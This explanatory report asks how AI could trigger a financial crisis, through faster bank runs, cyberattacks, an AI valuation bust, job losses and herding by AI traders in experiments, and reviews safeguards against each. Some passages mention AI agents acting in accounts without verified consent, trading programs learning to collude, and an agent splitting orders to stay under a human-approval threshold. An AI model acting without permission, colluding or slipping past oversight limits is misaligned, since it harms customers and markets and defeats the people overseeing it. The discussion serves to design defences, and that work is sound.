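Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology start-ups, had about $173 billion in deposits at the end of 2022, about 94% of them uninsured. It had bought long-term bonds that lost value when interest rates rose. On 8 March 2023, it announced a loss of $1.8 billion on a sale of bonds and a plan to raise new capital. The next day, customers withdrew $42 billion and asked to withdraw another $100 billion on 10 March. Regulators closed the bank that day.

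Customers withdrew $16.7 billion from Washington Mutual over about ten days before it failed in 2008. BTC-ECHO attributes much of the speed of the 2023 run on Silicon Valley Bank to phone banking and social media. But the bank's customers also knew one another and shared a few investors, who told them to withdraw their money, so it might have failed even if the technology had been slower.

Two more US banks failed within two months of Silicon Valley Bank's failure (Barr, 2025, *Risks And Challenges For Bank Regulation And Supervision*). The government guaranteed all deposits at Silicon Valley Bank and at Signature Bank, the next to fail, and the Fed offered emergency loans to other banks. Without these measures, more companies might have been unable to pay their staff, and more banks might have stopped lending to save cash.

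In his Milan speech, Barr said AI agents could speed up the next bank run. Until now, a customer has had to order each transfer. An agent could detect a higher interest rate elsewhere, or a sign of trouble, and move the money immediately. If many customers used similar agents, a run could develop in minutes, according to Infobae's *Grandes bancos detectaron asistentes de IA que intentan operar en cuentas* (2026).

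The speed of withdrawals matters because a bank needs time to turn its assets into cash. A sound bank might have $100 billion in deposits and $15 billion in cash, and be able to borrow another $10 billion a day against its loans. If frightened customers withdraw $40 billion over four days, the bank can pay them from its cash and new borrowing. If their AI agents all try to withdraw the $40 billion in one afternoon, the bank is at least $15 billion short, even though its loans are just as good.

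Barr also said that large banks had already found agents trying to act in customers' accounts, and that the banks couldn't verify whether the customers had agreed. He named no banks and gave no figures, so his warning about runs is a plausible forecast with very little data behind it.

An AI agent that manages a customer's deposits might make some bank runs less likely. A nervous customer may forget that insurance covers the whole balance, but a well-designed agent would check. However, the agent might also move the money to another bank for a slightly better interest rate. Banks would then have to hold more cash or pay more interest on deposits, and either would make loans more expensive.

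### An attack or failure at a shared provider

A cyberattack can cause a financial crisis if it stops payments that other firms are waiting for. On 8 November 2023, criminals disabled computers at the US securities unit of ICBC, China's largest bank. The unit couldn't settle its trades in US government bonds normally and temporarily owed the Bank of New York Mellon $9 billion, more than the unit's capital. ICBC supplied the cash. If several firms had lost their systems at once, the firms waiting for their payments might have been unable to pay their own debts.

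Many firms could lose their systems at the same time because they rely on the same few suppliers. In the 2024 British survey, the three cloud providers that firms named most often for their AI accounted for 73% of all mentions. For AI models, the top three accounted for 44%. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee listed dependence on AI suppliers among its main concerns in April 2025, along with correlated trading and cyberattacks. Boris Vujčić, vice-president of the European Central Bank, made a similar point about technology suppliers in November 2026, according to EconoTimes.

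AI could also help attackers find weaknesses faster. Anthropic's Claude Mythos model made this an urgent concern for financial regulators in 2026. In April, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then the Fed's chair, called the heads of large US banks to a meeting about the risk, Bloomberg reported. Mint's *AI stocks face correction risk as US Fed flags Big Tech debt* (2026) reported that 43% of market participants in the New York Fed's autumn survey named cyberattacks as a threat to financial stability, up from 20% in the spring. With only 23 respondents, that is a rise from about five people to ten. One of Barr's worries was AI agents that exploit such weaknesses without permission, according to CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system*.

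Past failures suggest that finance can survive a day or two without important systems. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers, including some at banks, but the main exchanges stayed open. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, US stock exchanges closed for four trading days, and the Fed lent banks large sums until payments returned to normal. An attack that corrupted the records of who owns what would be much harder to survive, because lending more money would not help if nobody knew whom to pay.

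### A fall in the price of AI companies

AI could be at the centre of a financial crisis simply because investors have paid too much for it. If customers buy less AI than data-centre builders expect, AI companies will lose value even if their software works well. In November 2026, the Fed closely examined how data centres are financed for the first time. The figures below come from Lichtenberg (2026), *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*.

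| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| New debt for advanced computing, 2026 up to October | More than $680 billion |
| The same for all of 2023 | $130 billion |
| Expected debt of the seven largest AI firms at the end of 2026 | More than $800 billion |
| Their other commitments, which don't count as debt | More than $3 trillion |
| Exposure of the largest US banks to technology firms, data centres, related funds and utilities | Close to $1 trillion |

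The $3 trillion includes leases that haven't started and contracts that require a firm to pay for a service even if it goes unused. The Fed cautions that this sum isn't directly comparable with debt, because it is a maximum and much of it would come due years from now.

Chip makers may also guarantee the resale value of their chips. For example, a chip maker might sell $10 billion of chips to a small cloud company and promise the company's lenders that the chips will be worth at least $4 billion in three years. If demand for AI disappoints and the chips fetch only $1 billion, the chip maker owes $3 billion just when its own sales are falling.

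Large firms have also invested more than $100 billion in AI developers and small cloud companies, which use the money to buy chips or computing from the same investors. Barr calls this "circular financing", according to Asianet Newsable's *Fed’s Barr Warns AI Investment Reversal Could Trigger ‘Self-Reinforcing Fire Sales’*. Such deals let a chip maker report strong sales before end customers have spent much on AI, so part of the apparent demand could disappear if the investment stopped.

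A fall in share prices could reach the rest of the economy through household spending and through debt. Households that feel poorer spend less. For illustration, if a crash wiped out $10 trillion of their wealth and they cut spending by 3 cents for each dollar lost, they would spend $300 billion less a year, roughly 1% of US output. A recession could therefore follow even if every bank survived. Losses could also spread through debt, because life insurers, high-yield bond funds and private lenders hold the riskier loans behind data centres, and hedge funds have borrowed to buy shares. Vujčić warned that withdrawals could also force investment funds to sell.

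The Bank for International Settlements noted in January 2026 that AI firms were shifting from funding investment with their earnings to borrowing for it. That makes the boom less like the technology bubble of 2000 and a little more like the housing boom, although the debt is still much smaller. Barr said he was less worried about direct losses for this reason, and he thought large banks' high capital gave them good protection. The biggest AI firms also earn a lot of cash, so their guarantees might keep losses away from weaker lenders. But the Fed also concluded that these firms could lose far more than their balance sheets suggest, as Schroeder (2026) reports in *AI rockets to top of worries about financial system*.

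The boom may also continue. The Fed's staff have begun to model several outcomes, from rapid growth to disappointment, and nobody can yet say which is most likely.

### Job losses

AI could also cause a crisis by succeeding, if it replaced workers much faster than they could find new jobs. People who lost their salaries would spend less, so other businesses would earn less and lay off staff too. Some of the unemployed would stop repaying their mortgages and credit cards, and banks with large losses would lend less. Job losses among well-paid office workers could be a particular problem, because banks have lent them large sums on the assumption that they would keep earning.

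The job losses would have to be very large. If each worker who lost a job cut spending by $20,000 a year, 15 million workers would have to lose their jobs to reduce spending by $300 billion, as much as in the share-price example. If a bank had $100 billion in loans and $10 billion in capital, and recovered half of each bad loan, it would lose all its capital only if borrowers defaulted on 20% of its loans, though it would cut lending well before that. US unemployment rose from 5% to 10% between December 2007 and October 2009, and even at the worst point in 2010, borrowers were behind on only about 11% of banks' home loans.

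There is no sign of job losses on this scale so far. In September 2026, Barr said AI had not yet had a material effect on the labour market but urged governments and businesses to prepare (Campbell 2026, *Barr*). A year earlier, Barr (2025), in *AI And Central Banking*, had cited a New York Fed survey in which firms planned to retrain staff and expected few layoffs, though some were hiring less. Slower hiring is less dangerous to banks than layoffs, because graduates who can't find a first job rarely have mortgages to default on.

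In late 2026, household debt was below its historical median as a share of national output, although late payments on car loans were unusually high. If AI makes companies more productive, they may lower prices or hire people for other work, and a government can support incomes in the meantime. These responses take time, so the danger depends on both how many jobs disappear and how quickly.

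## Do AI traders make markets less stable in experiments?

AI traders have made some simulated markets calmer and others more fragile. In one experiment, language models copied the crowd less than finance professionals did. In another, they kept prices close to an asset's true value until they all read the same false commentary. Prices then ended up further from that value than random trading would have left them. The outcome depends mostly on whether the information the traders share is correct, what they gain by following others, how they learn, and how the market turns orders into prices.

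### Do AI traders follow the crowd?

Herding means copying what others do instead of acting on one's own information. If enough traders do this, their trades stop revealing anything new, which economists call an information cascade. Herding is hard to identify in real markets because people who read the same news may act alike without copying anyone. *Herding, Momentum, and Reversal in China's A-Share Market* (2026) therefore distinguishes between intentional herding, in which traders learn from what others do, and unintentional herding, in which they respond to the same public signals or constraints.

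Researchers can tell the two apart in a laboratory because they know what each trader knows. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, repeated a 2009 experiment by Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino, replacing the original 32 finance professionals from London with four language models. Eight traders dealt in an asset that was equally likely to be worth 0 or 100. Each received a private signal, white for good or blue for bad, that was right 70% of the time. They traded one at a time, and everyone saw the earlier trades and the current price. Before each trade, the participants said what they would do with either signal, so the researchers could see who would ignore their signal.

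In one version of the experiment, the price adjusted fully to each trade, and traders always did best by following their own signal. The models bought on a good signal and sold on a bad one in 61% of decisions, compared with 46% for the professionals. In the other version, the price adjusted slowly, and the models followed their signal in 97% of decisions, compared with 51% for the professionals. The models made the same trade whatever their signal in at most 9% of decisions, compared with about 20% for the professionals. In those cases, the models traded against the crowd.

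When prices adjust slowly, traders can profit by copying earlier trades. After two purchases in the slow version, the price is only about 58. A trader with a bad signal should still value the asset at about 69, because the two earlier buyers probably had good signals, so buying is the better choice. Copying was the best choice in over a third of the models' decisions in this version, but they never copied.

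The models looked rational partly because they made a mistake. In nearly two thirds of their written explanations, they calculated the asset's value from their own signal alone, as 70 or 30, and ignored the information in earlier trades. This makes herding less likely, but it also reduces the models' profits. When Hansen and Lee told the models when herding was profitable, the models herded in 47% of decisions in the slow version, and their average payoff rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the experiment's currency. A real firm would also want its models to maximise profit, although nobody could tell it so precisely when herding is profitable.

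*Interacting Large Language Model Agents. Interpretable Models and Social Learning* (2024) supports the same concern with a proof that idealised language-model agents that learn from one another's actions eventually all take the same action, regardless of their private information. The models in Hansen and Lee's experiment were several generations older than those of late 2026, and a newer model that reasoned better about other traders might herd more.

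Language models may also follow experts more readily than crowds. In *Fin-Bias* (2026), models assessed companies from texts that either included or left out a professional analyst's rating. Without seeing the rating, models such as GPT-5 and Claude agreed with the analysts in roughly 85% to 90% of cases. Including it increased agreement for nearly all models. In some cases, the models may have agreed simply because the analysts were right.

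Hansen and Lee also found that when they made red the good signal and green the bad one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got every decision wrong, even though the instructions explained the colours. The more advanced Claude 3.7 Sonnet was unaffected. If many firms used a model with this weakness, they would all make the same error when a familiar signal changed its meaning.

### Shared information, right and wrong

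The traders in that experiment had different private signals. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, studied what happens when they share information. They simulated a market for one share over 100 rounds. The share's true value started at $100, jumped to $120 after a third of the rounds and fell to $90 after two thirds. Language-model traders saw recent prices, their own cash and holdings, and an imprecise estimate of the true value. The other traders bought and sold at random. After each round, the price changed according to this rule:

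new price = old price + δ × (shares bought − shares sold) / number of traders

The parameter δ (delta) sets how strongly orders move the price. It is small in a market with many willing buyers and sellers, and large in one with few.

Tracking error, the average gap between the price and the true value, fell steadily as language models replaced the random traders. With only language models trading, it was about $1.33 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, $1.69 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and $2.10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Gemini did best because it traded most aggressively when the price was wrong. The models acted alike, but they all pushed the price toward the true value.

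Then every trader received eight comments in each round, all claiming that the estimate of the true value was 25–30% too high. If the true value has just risen to $120 and the price is still $100, a trader should buy, but one that believes the comments values the share at less than $100 and sells. With only language models in the market, the tracking error was five to seven times as large as with only random traders. Under neutral comments, all of the models' orders had pushed the price towards the true value. Under the false comments, 68% of Gemini's orders did so, 54% of Haiku's and 42% of Sonnet's.

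Random traders did better because their mistakes partly cancelled out. The false comments were an extreme test, though, because they were unanimous and constant, and the traders had no other source to check. Human traders might have believed them too, but the experiment didn't include any.

Ross and colleagues also tested whether more capable models act more alike. Seven models each responded to 64 market scenarios, and the researchers compared the parts of their responses that the gap between price and value did not explain. These parts were more similar between pairs of models that scored higher on general tests of ability. Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference. Because the models' behaviour was correlated, even a very large mix of models would have kept about half of one model's unexplained variation.

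This suggests that two suppliers may not provide two independent opinions. However, the evidence is weaker than 21 pairs would suggest, because they came from only seven models. Each model appeared in six pairs, so one unusual model could have affected many of the comparisons. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) cites a similar result from a prediction market, where ten language-model forecasters were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent ones.

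In Wang and Saxena's simulation, AI agents made a crash worse even without false information. The researchers measured how three newer models traded, then simulated a market with hundreds of agents that made decisions the same way. In a crash the size of the one in 2010, prices fell by 9.2%, and by 17.3% when the researchers added 400 agents that sold as prices fell. In other runs with 400 agents, false information caused a crash every time. Each agent sold all its holdings in a single order, and all the orders arrived within one decision cycle.

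### Investors that learn from losses

A trader's method of learning can cause a run even when the economy is strong. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *Ex Machina*, simulated a fund with 50 investors, 30 of whom could withdraw early. An investor who withdrew received 1. One who stayed received, on average,

(50 − 1.25W) / (50 − W) × 2θ

W is the number of investors who withdraw, and θ (theta) is the strength of the economy, from 0 to 1. The 1.25 is there because the fund has to sell $1.25 of assets to raise $1 quickly, and the remaining investors bear that loss.

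If θ is 0.6 and nobody withdraws, staying pays 1.2, more than withdrawing. If 20 others withdraw, staying pays exactly 1. If 29 do, it pays only about 0.79. Each investor's best choice therefore depends on what the others do. Below a θ of 0.5, withdrawing is best whatever the others do, and above about 0.77, staying is best.

The researchers tested two kinds of AI investor. One used Q-learning, a trial-and-error method in which a program scores each action and adjusts the score after every result. The other was a language model, DeepSeek's R1, which received the rules in words and reasoned about them once.

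When the fund always paid, both the language models and the Q-learning investors behaved sensibly if the economy was very strong or very weak. The researchers then added a risk of default without changing the average payment. Investors who stayed now received the full return with probability θ and nothing otherwise. The language models behaved almost exactly as before, but nearly all the Q-learning investors withdrew, even when the economy was so strong that staying was clearly better.

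This happened because a run of defaults could teach a Q-learning investor to withdraw even when staying paid more on average. After each result, the investor's new score was 90% of the old score plus 10% of the payment. Suppose θ is 0.8 and the score for staying has reached its correct value of 1.6, while the score for withdrawing is 1. One default lowers the score for staying to 1.44, and five in a row lower it to about 0.94, which is below the score for withdrawing. Such a streak is rare, but training lasted 500,000 rounds, and the program experimented less and less as training went on. Once it had stopped staying, it had few chances to correct the score. Each investor that left also reduced the payment to those who stayed, which lowered their scores too.

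Psychologists call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove will never sit on a cold one either. Slower learning only delayed the effect, but smaller losses weakened it. When Q-learning investors recovered 75% of their money after a default and the average return stayed the same, they no longer withdrew in economies where staying was clearly better, at least during the simulation.

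The language models had a different weakness. At intermediate values of θ, some withdrew and others stayed, although all 30 were copies of the same model with identical instructions and the lowest temperature setting. Their written reasoning showed that they split because some assumed the rest would choose the best joint outcome, while others prepared for the worst. A bank or regulator would find it hard to predict how many would withdraw.

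Giving each copy of the language model a slightly different private estimate of θ made the group more predictable. Each copy then calculated a cut-off below which it should withdraw, on the assumption that the others would do the same. Copies of the same model therefore do not necessarily behave identically.

### How algorithms learn to collude

Herding traders follow one another and often lose money as a result, whereas colluding traders profit by competing less. Suppose two traders both know that a share priced at $100 is worth $112. The price rises by $1 for every 1,000 shares they buy, and both pay the final price. The table shows one trader's profit for each combination of purchases.

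| | Other trader buys 3,000 | Other trader buys 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Trader buys 3,000 | $18,000 | $15,000 |
| Trader buys 4,000 | $20,000 | $16,000 |

On a single day, each trader earns more by buying 4,000 shares, whatever the other does, so both do this and earn $16,000 each. If both held back, each would earn $18,000. They can keep holding back if they meet every day and each responds to an unexpectedly high price by buying 4,000 shares a day for the next few days. A trader who cheats then gains $2,000 once but loses $2,000 on each day of retaliation, so cheating is unprofitable if retaliation lasts more than one day.

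A learning program can arrive at this rule without anyone programming it or agreeing to it. It tries trading different amounts, tracks its profits, and may find that aggressive buying leads to poor results later. Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji simulated such programs in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025). Without communicating, the programs earned more than they would have in a competitive market.

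Dou, Goldstein and Ji found two ways the programs could end up colluding. The first was retaliation of the kind described above, which works when traders can tell from the price that somebody has traded too much. In a market with many random orders, a high price is poor evidence of cheating, but the programs could still collude because they shared a learning bias. A program that bought aggressively on an unlucky day and lost money might rarely try it again. If its competitors learned the same lesson, all of them would trade cautiously. This resembles the hot stove effect, except that the traders profit from their shared mistake. According to Anand and colleagues, a 2024 study by Sara Fish and co-authors found that language models also learned to collude in a repeated pricing game.

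Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) describe collusion as "win-win" for the traders and the run on their fund as "lose-lose" in *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, a summary of their work for the European Central Bank.

| | Why traders act alike | Who gains or loses | Effect on prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herding | They copy others' trades | They gain if the crowd is right and lose if it is wrong | Prices may move too far |
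| Collusion | Each has learned that competing harder pays less | They gain at other investors' expense | Prices move too little |
| Run | Each expects to lose by staying | Most of them lose | Forced sales push prices down |

In the example with two traders, collusion leaves the price at $106 instead of $108, further from the true value of $112. This is unfair to whoever sold the shares, but it is not a crash. The danger to stability is indirect. If informed traders trade less on what they know, prices may take longer to reflect a bank's troubles, and the eventual correction may be larger.

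### Dependence and extreme losses

Average results can hide the danger of a shared model, because most days are uneventful. Risk managers therefore use measures such as 1% expected shortfall, the average loss over the worst 1% of days.

Suppose 1,000 firms each have an AI agent that makes a $1 million error on 1% of days. The average total loss is $10 million a day. If the errors are independent, the expected shortfall (the average loss on the worst 1% of days) is about $19 million, because only about nine more agents fail on those days than on an average day. If all the agents run on one model and fail together, the average loss is still $10 million a day, but the expected shortfall is $1 billion.

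Adding firms lowers the expected shortfall per firm only if the agents' errors are independent. With 10,000 firms, it then falls from about $19,000 to about $13,000. If the agents always fail together, it remains $1 million. Even a rare shared failure can matter. If it happened on one day in 1,000, it would account for a tenth of the worst 1% of days, and with 1,000 firms those days alone would add $100 million to the combined expected shortfall.

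Nagaraj and Lee (2026) prove in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* that when agents share a model, expected shortfall (the average harm in the worst cases) cannot fall below a certain level, however many agents there are. When the agents can respond to one another, they find that both the average harm and this minimum level rise as agents defer more to their peers.

A simple case shows how deference multiplies errors. Let each agent's error rate be 1% plus a fraction *d* of the average error rate among the others. The average rate *r* must then satisfy r = 1% + d × r, which gives

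r = 1% / (1 − d)

The error rate is 1% with no deference, 2% if *d* is 0.5, and 5% if *d* is 0.8. If agents rely on one another more during a crisis, error rates can rise at every firm at once, even if the agents use different models and no outside event has affected them all. Nagaraj and Lee describe their numbers as illustrative, so their theory explains how extreme losses could grow but does not estimate how likely they are.

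### How far toy markets differ from real ones

Hansen and Lee stress that they were not trying to model a realistic market. The other simulations are also far from realistic, and their simplifications don't all bias the results in the same direction.

| In the simulations | In real markets | Simulated markets may look |
|---|---|---|
| Traders use only their own money | Many investors borrow, and lenders can force them to sell | Too safe |
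| One share or one fund | Losses in one market can force sales in another | Too safe |
| Every AI trader reads the same false comments | Some traders have better information and profit from others' mistakes | Too dangerous |
| Language models keep their instructions whatever happens | Firms change or switch off a model that loses money | Too dangerous |
| A fixed rule turns orders into prices | Buyers may disappear in a panic or arrive when prices look cheap | Either |

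The most serious omission is probably borrowing, because debt is largely what turns a fall in prices into a crisis. Ross and colleagues measured how far prices strayed from the true value, but no simulated bank lost money as a result. None of these experiments can therefore show whether AI traders would cause or prevent a crisis.

The mix of traders is also unrealistic. Ross and colleagues combined each model only with random traders, and Anand and colleagues tested learning programs and language models separately. Real markets contain both, along with pension funds, banks and amateurs. Gong's theoretical model allows for varied agents, but Gong used real data only to study the narrower question of how share prices reacted to announcements about AI agents.

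Better data may come from ordinary investors before it comes from banks. Wang and Saxena report that Robinhood, a US brokerage for individuals, had more than 150,000 accounts for trading by AI agents by September 2026. Researchers could use records from these accounts to check whether the agents sell together when prices fall, as they did in the simulation, but the records would reveal little about a severe crisis until one happened.

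## What can stop a crash driven by AI systems?

Most safeguards against a crash driven by AI systems existed before AI agents. A trading firm can block a bad order, an exchange can halt a falling market, and a central bank can lend to banks that run short of cash. The later a safeguard acts, the more firms it usually affects and the more damage has already happened.

### Limits and kill switches inside the firm

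A pre-trade control is a check that software makes on an order before it reaches an exchange. The US market access rule, which the SEC adopted in November 2010, requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to use these controls. The controls must block orders that exceed a set amount of credit or capital, and orders whose price or size suggests a mistake. With narrow exceptions, the broker has to run the checks, so a client such as a hedge fund can't loosen its own limits.

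Knight Capital was the first firm the SEC penalised under this rule, for its faulty 2012 program. Knight had set a $2 million limit for the account where the unwanted trades accumulated, but no software enforced it. After 45 minutes, the firm held about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own.

A limit that blocks an order is much stronger than one that only warns. On 2 May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but created an order for $444 billion. The bank's systems blocked $255 billion of it. The trader could override the warnings on the remaining $189 billion without reading them all, and that part went to a selling program. The program sold $1.4 billion before the trader cancelled the order, and Swedish shares briefly fell by about 8%. Warnings that an AI agent could dismiss would have the same weakness.

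The EU's rules on algorithmic trading, which took effect in 2018, also require testing and a kill switch. A firm must test a trading program away from the live market, then introduce it gradually, within tight limits. Once a year, it must check that its systems can handle twice the busiest message traffic of the previous six months. Another control disables a strategy after a set number of repeated trades until an employee turns it back on. This control might have stopped Knight's program much sooner. Staff must receive alerts within five seconds of a problem, and the kill switch must be able to cancel all the firm's waiting orders at once.

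A kill switch can't reverse completed trades, and stopping halfway can be costly. An agent might plan to buy $600 million of shares for a fund and then sell futures to protect it against a fall in their price. If a manager stops the agent before it sells the futures, the fund holds the shares unprotected, and a 5% fall costs it $30 million. The firm therefore needs a plan for the remaining positions and someone who can carry it out without the agent.

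### Approval by a person above a threshold

The Financial Stability Board published a draft of its guidance, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, on 10 June 2026 and the final version on 15 October. The draft offered financial firms a "menu" of 12 practices. Four are about managing the whole organisation, six are about choosing, testing and supervising each AI system, and two are about cyber risks and outside suppliers. The tenth practice is human oversight that suits the system's risk and autonomy. The practices are not legally binding, and small firms may adapt them.

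In the final version, the FSB is stricter about agents. According to CNA, the FSB calls more intensive oversight critical in higher-risk uses and tells firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask a person for approval. It also dropped the draft's advice to treat AI as "synthetic employees", because agents do not reason like humans.

A rule that requires approval based on the size of each order is easy to get around, even unintentionally. If an agent must ask before any sale above $5 million, it can still sell $20 million without asking by placing ten orders of $2 million, perhaps because smaller orders get better prices. A limit on total sales per hour would close this gap.

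The workload of approving decisions is a harder problem. If an agent makes 10,000 decisions a day and 1% of them need approval, a manager who spends three minutes on each has five hours of work. On a day when prices swing wildly, 10% might need approval, which would take 50 hours. The firm must also decide what happens when nobody answers a request. Refusing an unapproved purchase is usually safe, but refusing a hedge can leave the firm exposed.

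In *Agents of change*, a speech on 30 June 2026, Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, doubted that a person could realistically approve everything AI agents do. Triggers for human approval would let people concentrate on the riskiest actions, but they wouldn't help if a thousand firms each made a small sale that needed no approval.

### Halts for the whole market and for single shares

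An exchange can respond to combined selling because it receives everyone's orders. US share trading halts when the S&P 500 falls far enough below the previous day's close. The table assumes a close of 7,000.

| Fall from previous close | Index level | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 6,510 | 15-minute halt, if before 3:25 p.m. |
| 13% | 6,090 | Another 15-minute halt, if before 3:25 p.m. |
| 20% | 5,600 | Trading ends for the day |

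If the index reached 6,510 at 10:40 a.m., trading would stop until 10:55. The index could then drop to 6,200 without another halt, because that is a fall of only 11.4% from the previous close. If the index first reached 6,510 at 3:30 p.m., trading would continue unless the index fell to 5,600.

A trading halt gives people time to discover that a headline is false, find a faulty program or raise money to buy, but it does not remove a good reason to sell. If AI agents at many firms are still relying on the same false report after a 15-minute halt, they will submit the same orders when trading resumes.

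Individual shares have price bands. For most shares in large US companies, the band is normally 5% above and below the average price of the last five minutes. If that average is $100, nobody can trade below $95. If the best offer to sell stays at $95 for 15 seconds, trading in the share pauses for five minutes. The bands would have prevented the one-cent trades of the 2010 flash crash.

Many trading pauses at once can cause confusion. On 24 August 2015, US exchanges paused trading 1,278 times in 471 shares and funds. Some of the funds held shares that were paused or had not yet started trading, so traders could not work out what the funds were worth and were less willing to buy them.

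A trading halt in one market can also worsen a fall in another. *The sterling 'flash event' of 7 October 2016* (2017), a report by a committee of central banks, found that a pause in sterling futures contributed to the currency's fall. Some dealers relied on futures prices, so they stopped quoting prices for the currency itself when the futures stopped trading. Currencies and most bonds trade directly between firms around the world, so no single exchange can halt trading in them.

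### When a halt speeds up selling

Investors who expect a trading halt may sell early to avoid being trapped, which economists call the magnet effect. On 1 January 2016, China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker that halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. The market hit both limits on 4 January, the first trading day. On 7 January, shares fell 5% within about 15 minutes of opening, and the fall reached 7% soon after trading resumed. The authorities suspended the circuit breaker that evening.

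Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, developed a mathematical model of how a circuit breaker can make a trading halt more likely. Optimistic investors borrow from pessimistic ones to buy more shares. The optimists can't sell during a halt, so they could lose more than they own if bad news arrived. So before the halt, they sell shares to the pessimists to repay their loans. At the threshold that triggers the halt, the price depends only on what the pessimists are willing to pay. As the price approaches this threshold, it becomes more volatile and more likely to reach the threshold than it would be without the circuit breaker.

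A fund that needs cash by noon faces a similar choice. If it sells now, it might have to accept a price that is $1 million worse. If it estimates a 40% chance of a halt that would cost it $5 million, waiting has an expected loss of $2 million, so it sells. Each fund that sells for this reason makes a halt more likely. AI agents could strengthen this effect, because they can recalculate the chance of a halt continuously and may all use similar methods.

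The US experience is more encouraging. A 7% fall in the index halted trading four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread, and the index didn't reach the next threshold, a 13% fall, on any of those days. The exchanges' own review concluded that the halts had calmed the market. Four halts are not much evidence, though, and the Fed was also taking emergency measures that month. The wider gap between US thresholds may partly explain the difference from China. After a first halt, US shares can fall another six percentage points before the next one, whereas Chinese shares could fall only two.

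### Lending, capital and limits on borrowing

A trading halt does not help a firm that must repay its lenders by evening. A central bank can lend cash against the firm's loans and bonds, so a sound firm need not sell them cheaply. It can lend only if the firm has assets to pledge and has made the arrangements in advance. Silicon Valley Bank did not test its ability to borrow from the Fed in 2022, and when the run began the following year, it could not pledge enough assets in time.

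International liquidity rules require large banks to hold enough cash and easily sold assets to survive 30 days of heavy withdrawals. For many uninsured company deposits, the rules assume that customers withdraw 40% in that time. Silicon Valley Bank's customers withdrew or tried to withdraw about 80% of all its deposits in two days. AI agents acting for customers could withdraw money even faster, so pledging assets in advance, which lets a bank borrow against them quickly, may matter more than holding a somewhat larger reserve.

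Since January 2025, the Bank of England has also been able to lend to pension funds and insurers when the market for UK government bonds, called gilts, breaks down. These loans could prevent the kind of forced selling that led the Bank to buy gilts in 2022. Hedge funds are not eligible, although their borrowing is one of the main worries.

Capital rules protect against losses, which emergency loans can't do. UK banks must have core capital of about 13% of their assets, with risky assets counting for more. This includes a 2% buffer that the Bank of England can release in bad times. A bank with £100 billion of assets on this measure needs £13 billion of capital. If it loses £2 billion and the Bank of England releases the buffer, it still meets the requirement and has less reason to cut lending.

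Nevertheless, at the 19 November meeting where it discussed AI agents, the Bank's Financial Policy Committee completed a review that will lower these requirements for major banks by about half a percentage point. The Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026) argues that this will support lending and that banks can survive a much worse downturn than the Committee expects, but that cutting much further would endanger stability. It also acknowledges that the changes might allow more borrowing outside banks.

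The Bank's plans for the gilt market could reduce that danger directly. A fund can borrow cash by handing over gilts and agreeing to buy them back later. The lender may lend less than the gilts are worth, and the difference is called a haircut. With a 2% haircut, a fund needs £2 million of its own money to hold £100 million of gilts. Haircuts in this market are often zero, so a fund often needs none of its own money. The Bank plans to publish a timetable for reforms in the first half of 2027.

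These reforms would apply whether or not a fund used AI, which makes sense because the lender needs its money back either way. Hedge funds that reduced their borrowing worsened the fall in AI companies' shares after the US elections in November 2026, according to the committee's record. The damage to other markets was limited.

### Oversight of shared technology suppliers

If a bank's cloud provider fails, cash does not restore the bank's records. In November 2025, the EU designated 19 technology firms, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure, as critical to finance (Insurance Journal, *UK Regulators Agree Deal to Coordinate With EU*, 2026). EU supervisors can inspect these firms and recommend changes. British and EU regulators agreed in January 2026 to cooperate on this oversight.

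Britain began overseeing critical technology suppliers to its financial sector on 13 July 2026, starting with units of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026). The government added five more suppliers on 17 November. HM Treasury's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* (2026) states that oversight covers only the systemic services that suppliers provide to the financial sector, and that banks remain responsible for managing the risks from their own suppliers.

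Regulators can find poor back-ups before an outage and make suppliers practise recovering from one. They can't quickly create an alternative to a supplier that everyone uses, and a language model can mislead many firms even when the service is working perfectly. The Bank's committee concluded that the British regime would only partly address the risks from the most advanced AI.

Breeden raised the possibility of systems that would let one bank take over another's basic functions, as Ukraine's "Power Banking" programme does. She also asked whether important firms should have a completely separate backup system. Both would be expensive, but they could help after any outage, including one caused by a cyberattack that used AI.

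Each of these safeguards suits some routes to a crisis and not others.

| Route to a crisis | Most useful safeguard | What would help little |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty program at one firm | Order limits and a kill switch | A market-wide halt, which waits for a large fall |
| Many funds selling at once | Larger haircuts beforehand, then a halt | Limits on each firm's orders |
| False headline | A halt long enough for a denial | Bank capital |
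| Run on a sound bank | Deposit insurance and central bank lending | A halt in share trading |
| Failure of a shared supplier | Separate back-ups | Extra capital |
| Collapse in the value of AI companies | Bank capital and limits on borrowing | Kill switches, because the software may be working properly |

### A market-wide stop for faulty AI

In her June speech, Breeden asked whether markets need new safeguards that would "limit or stop trading market-wide if faulty AI models cause market meltdown". A news report carried by Euronext listed this among measures the Bank was considering, but Breeden presented it more tentatively, as a question that simulations could explore. The Bank is working on such simulations with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements to find out which features of AI agents lead to herding. The simulations could also test whether agents' goals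 might include public aims such as stability.

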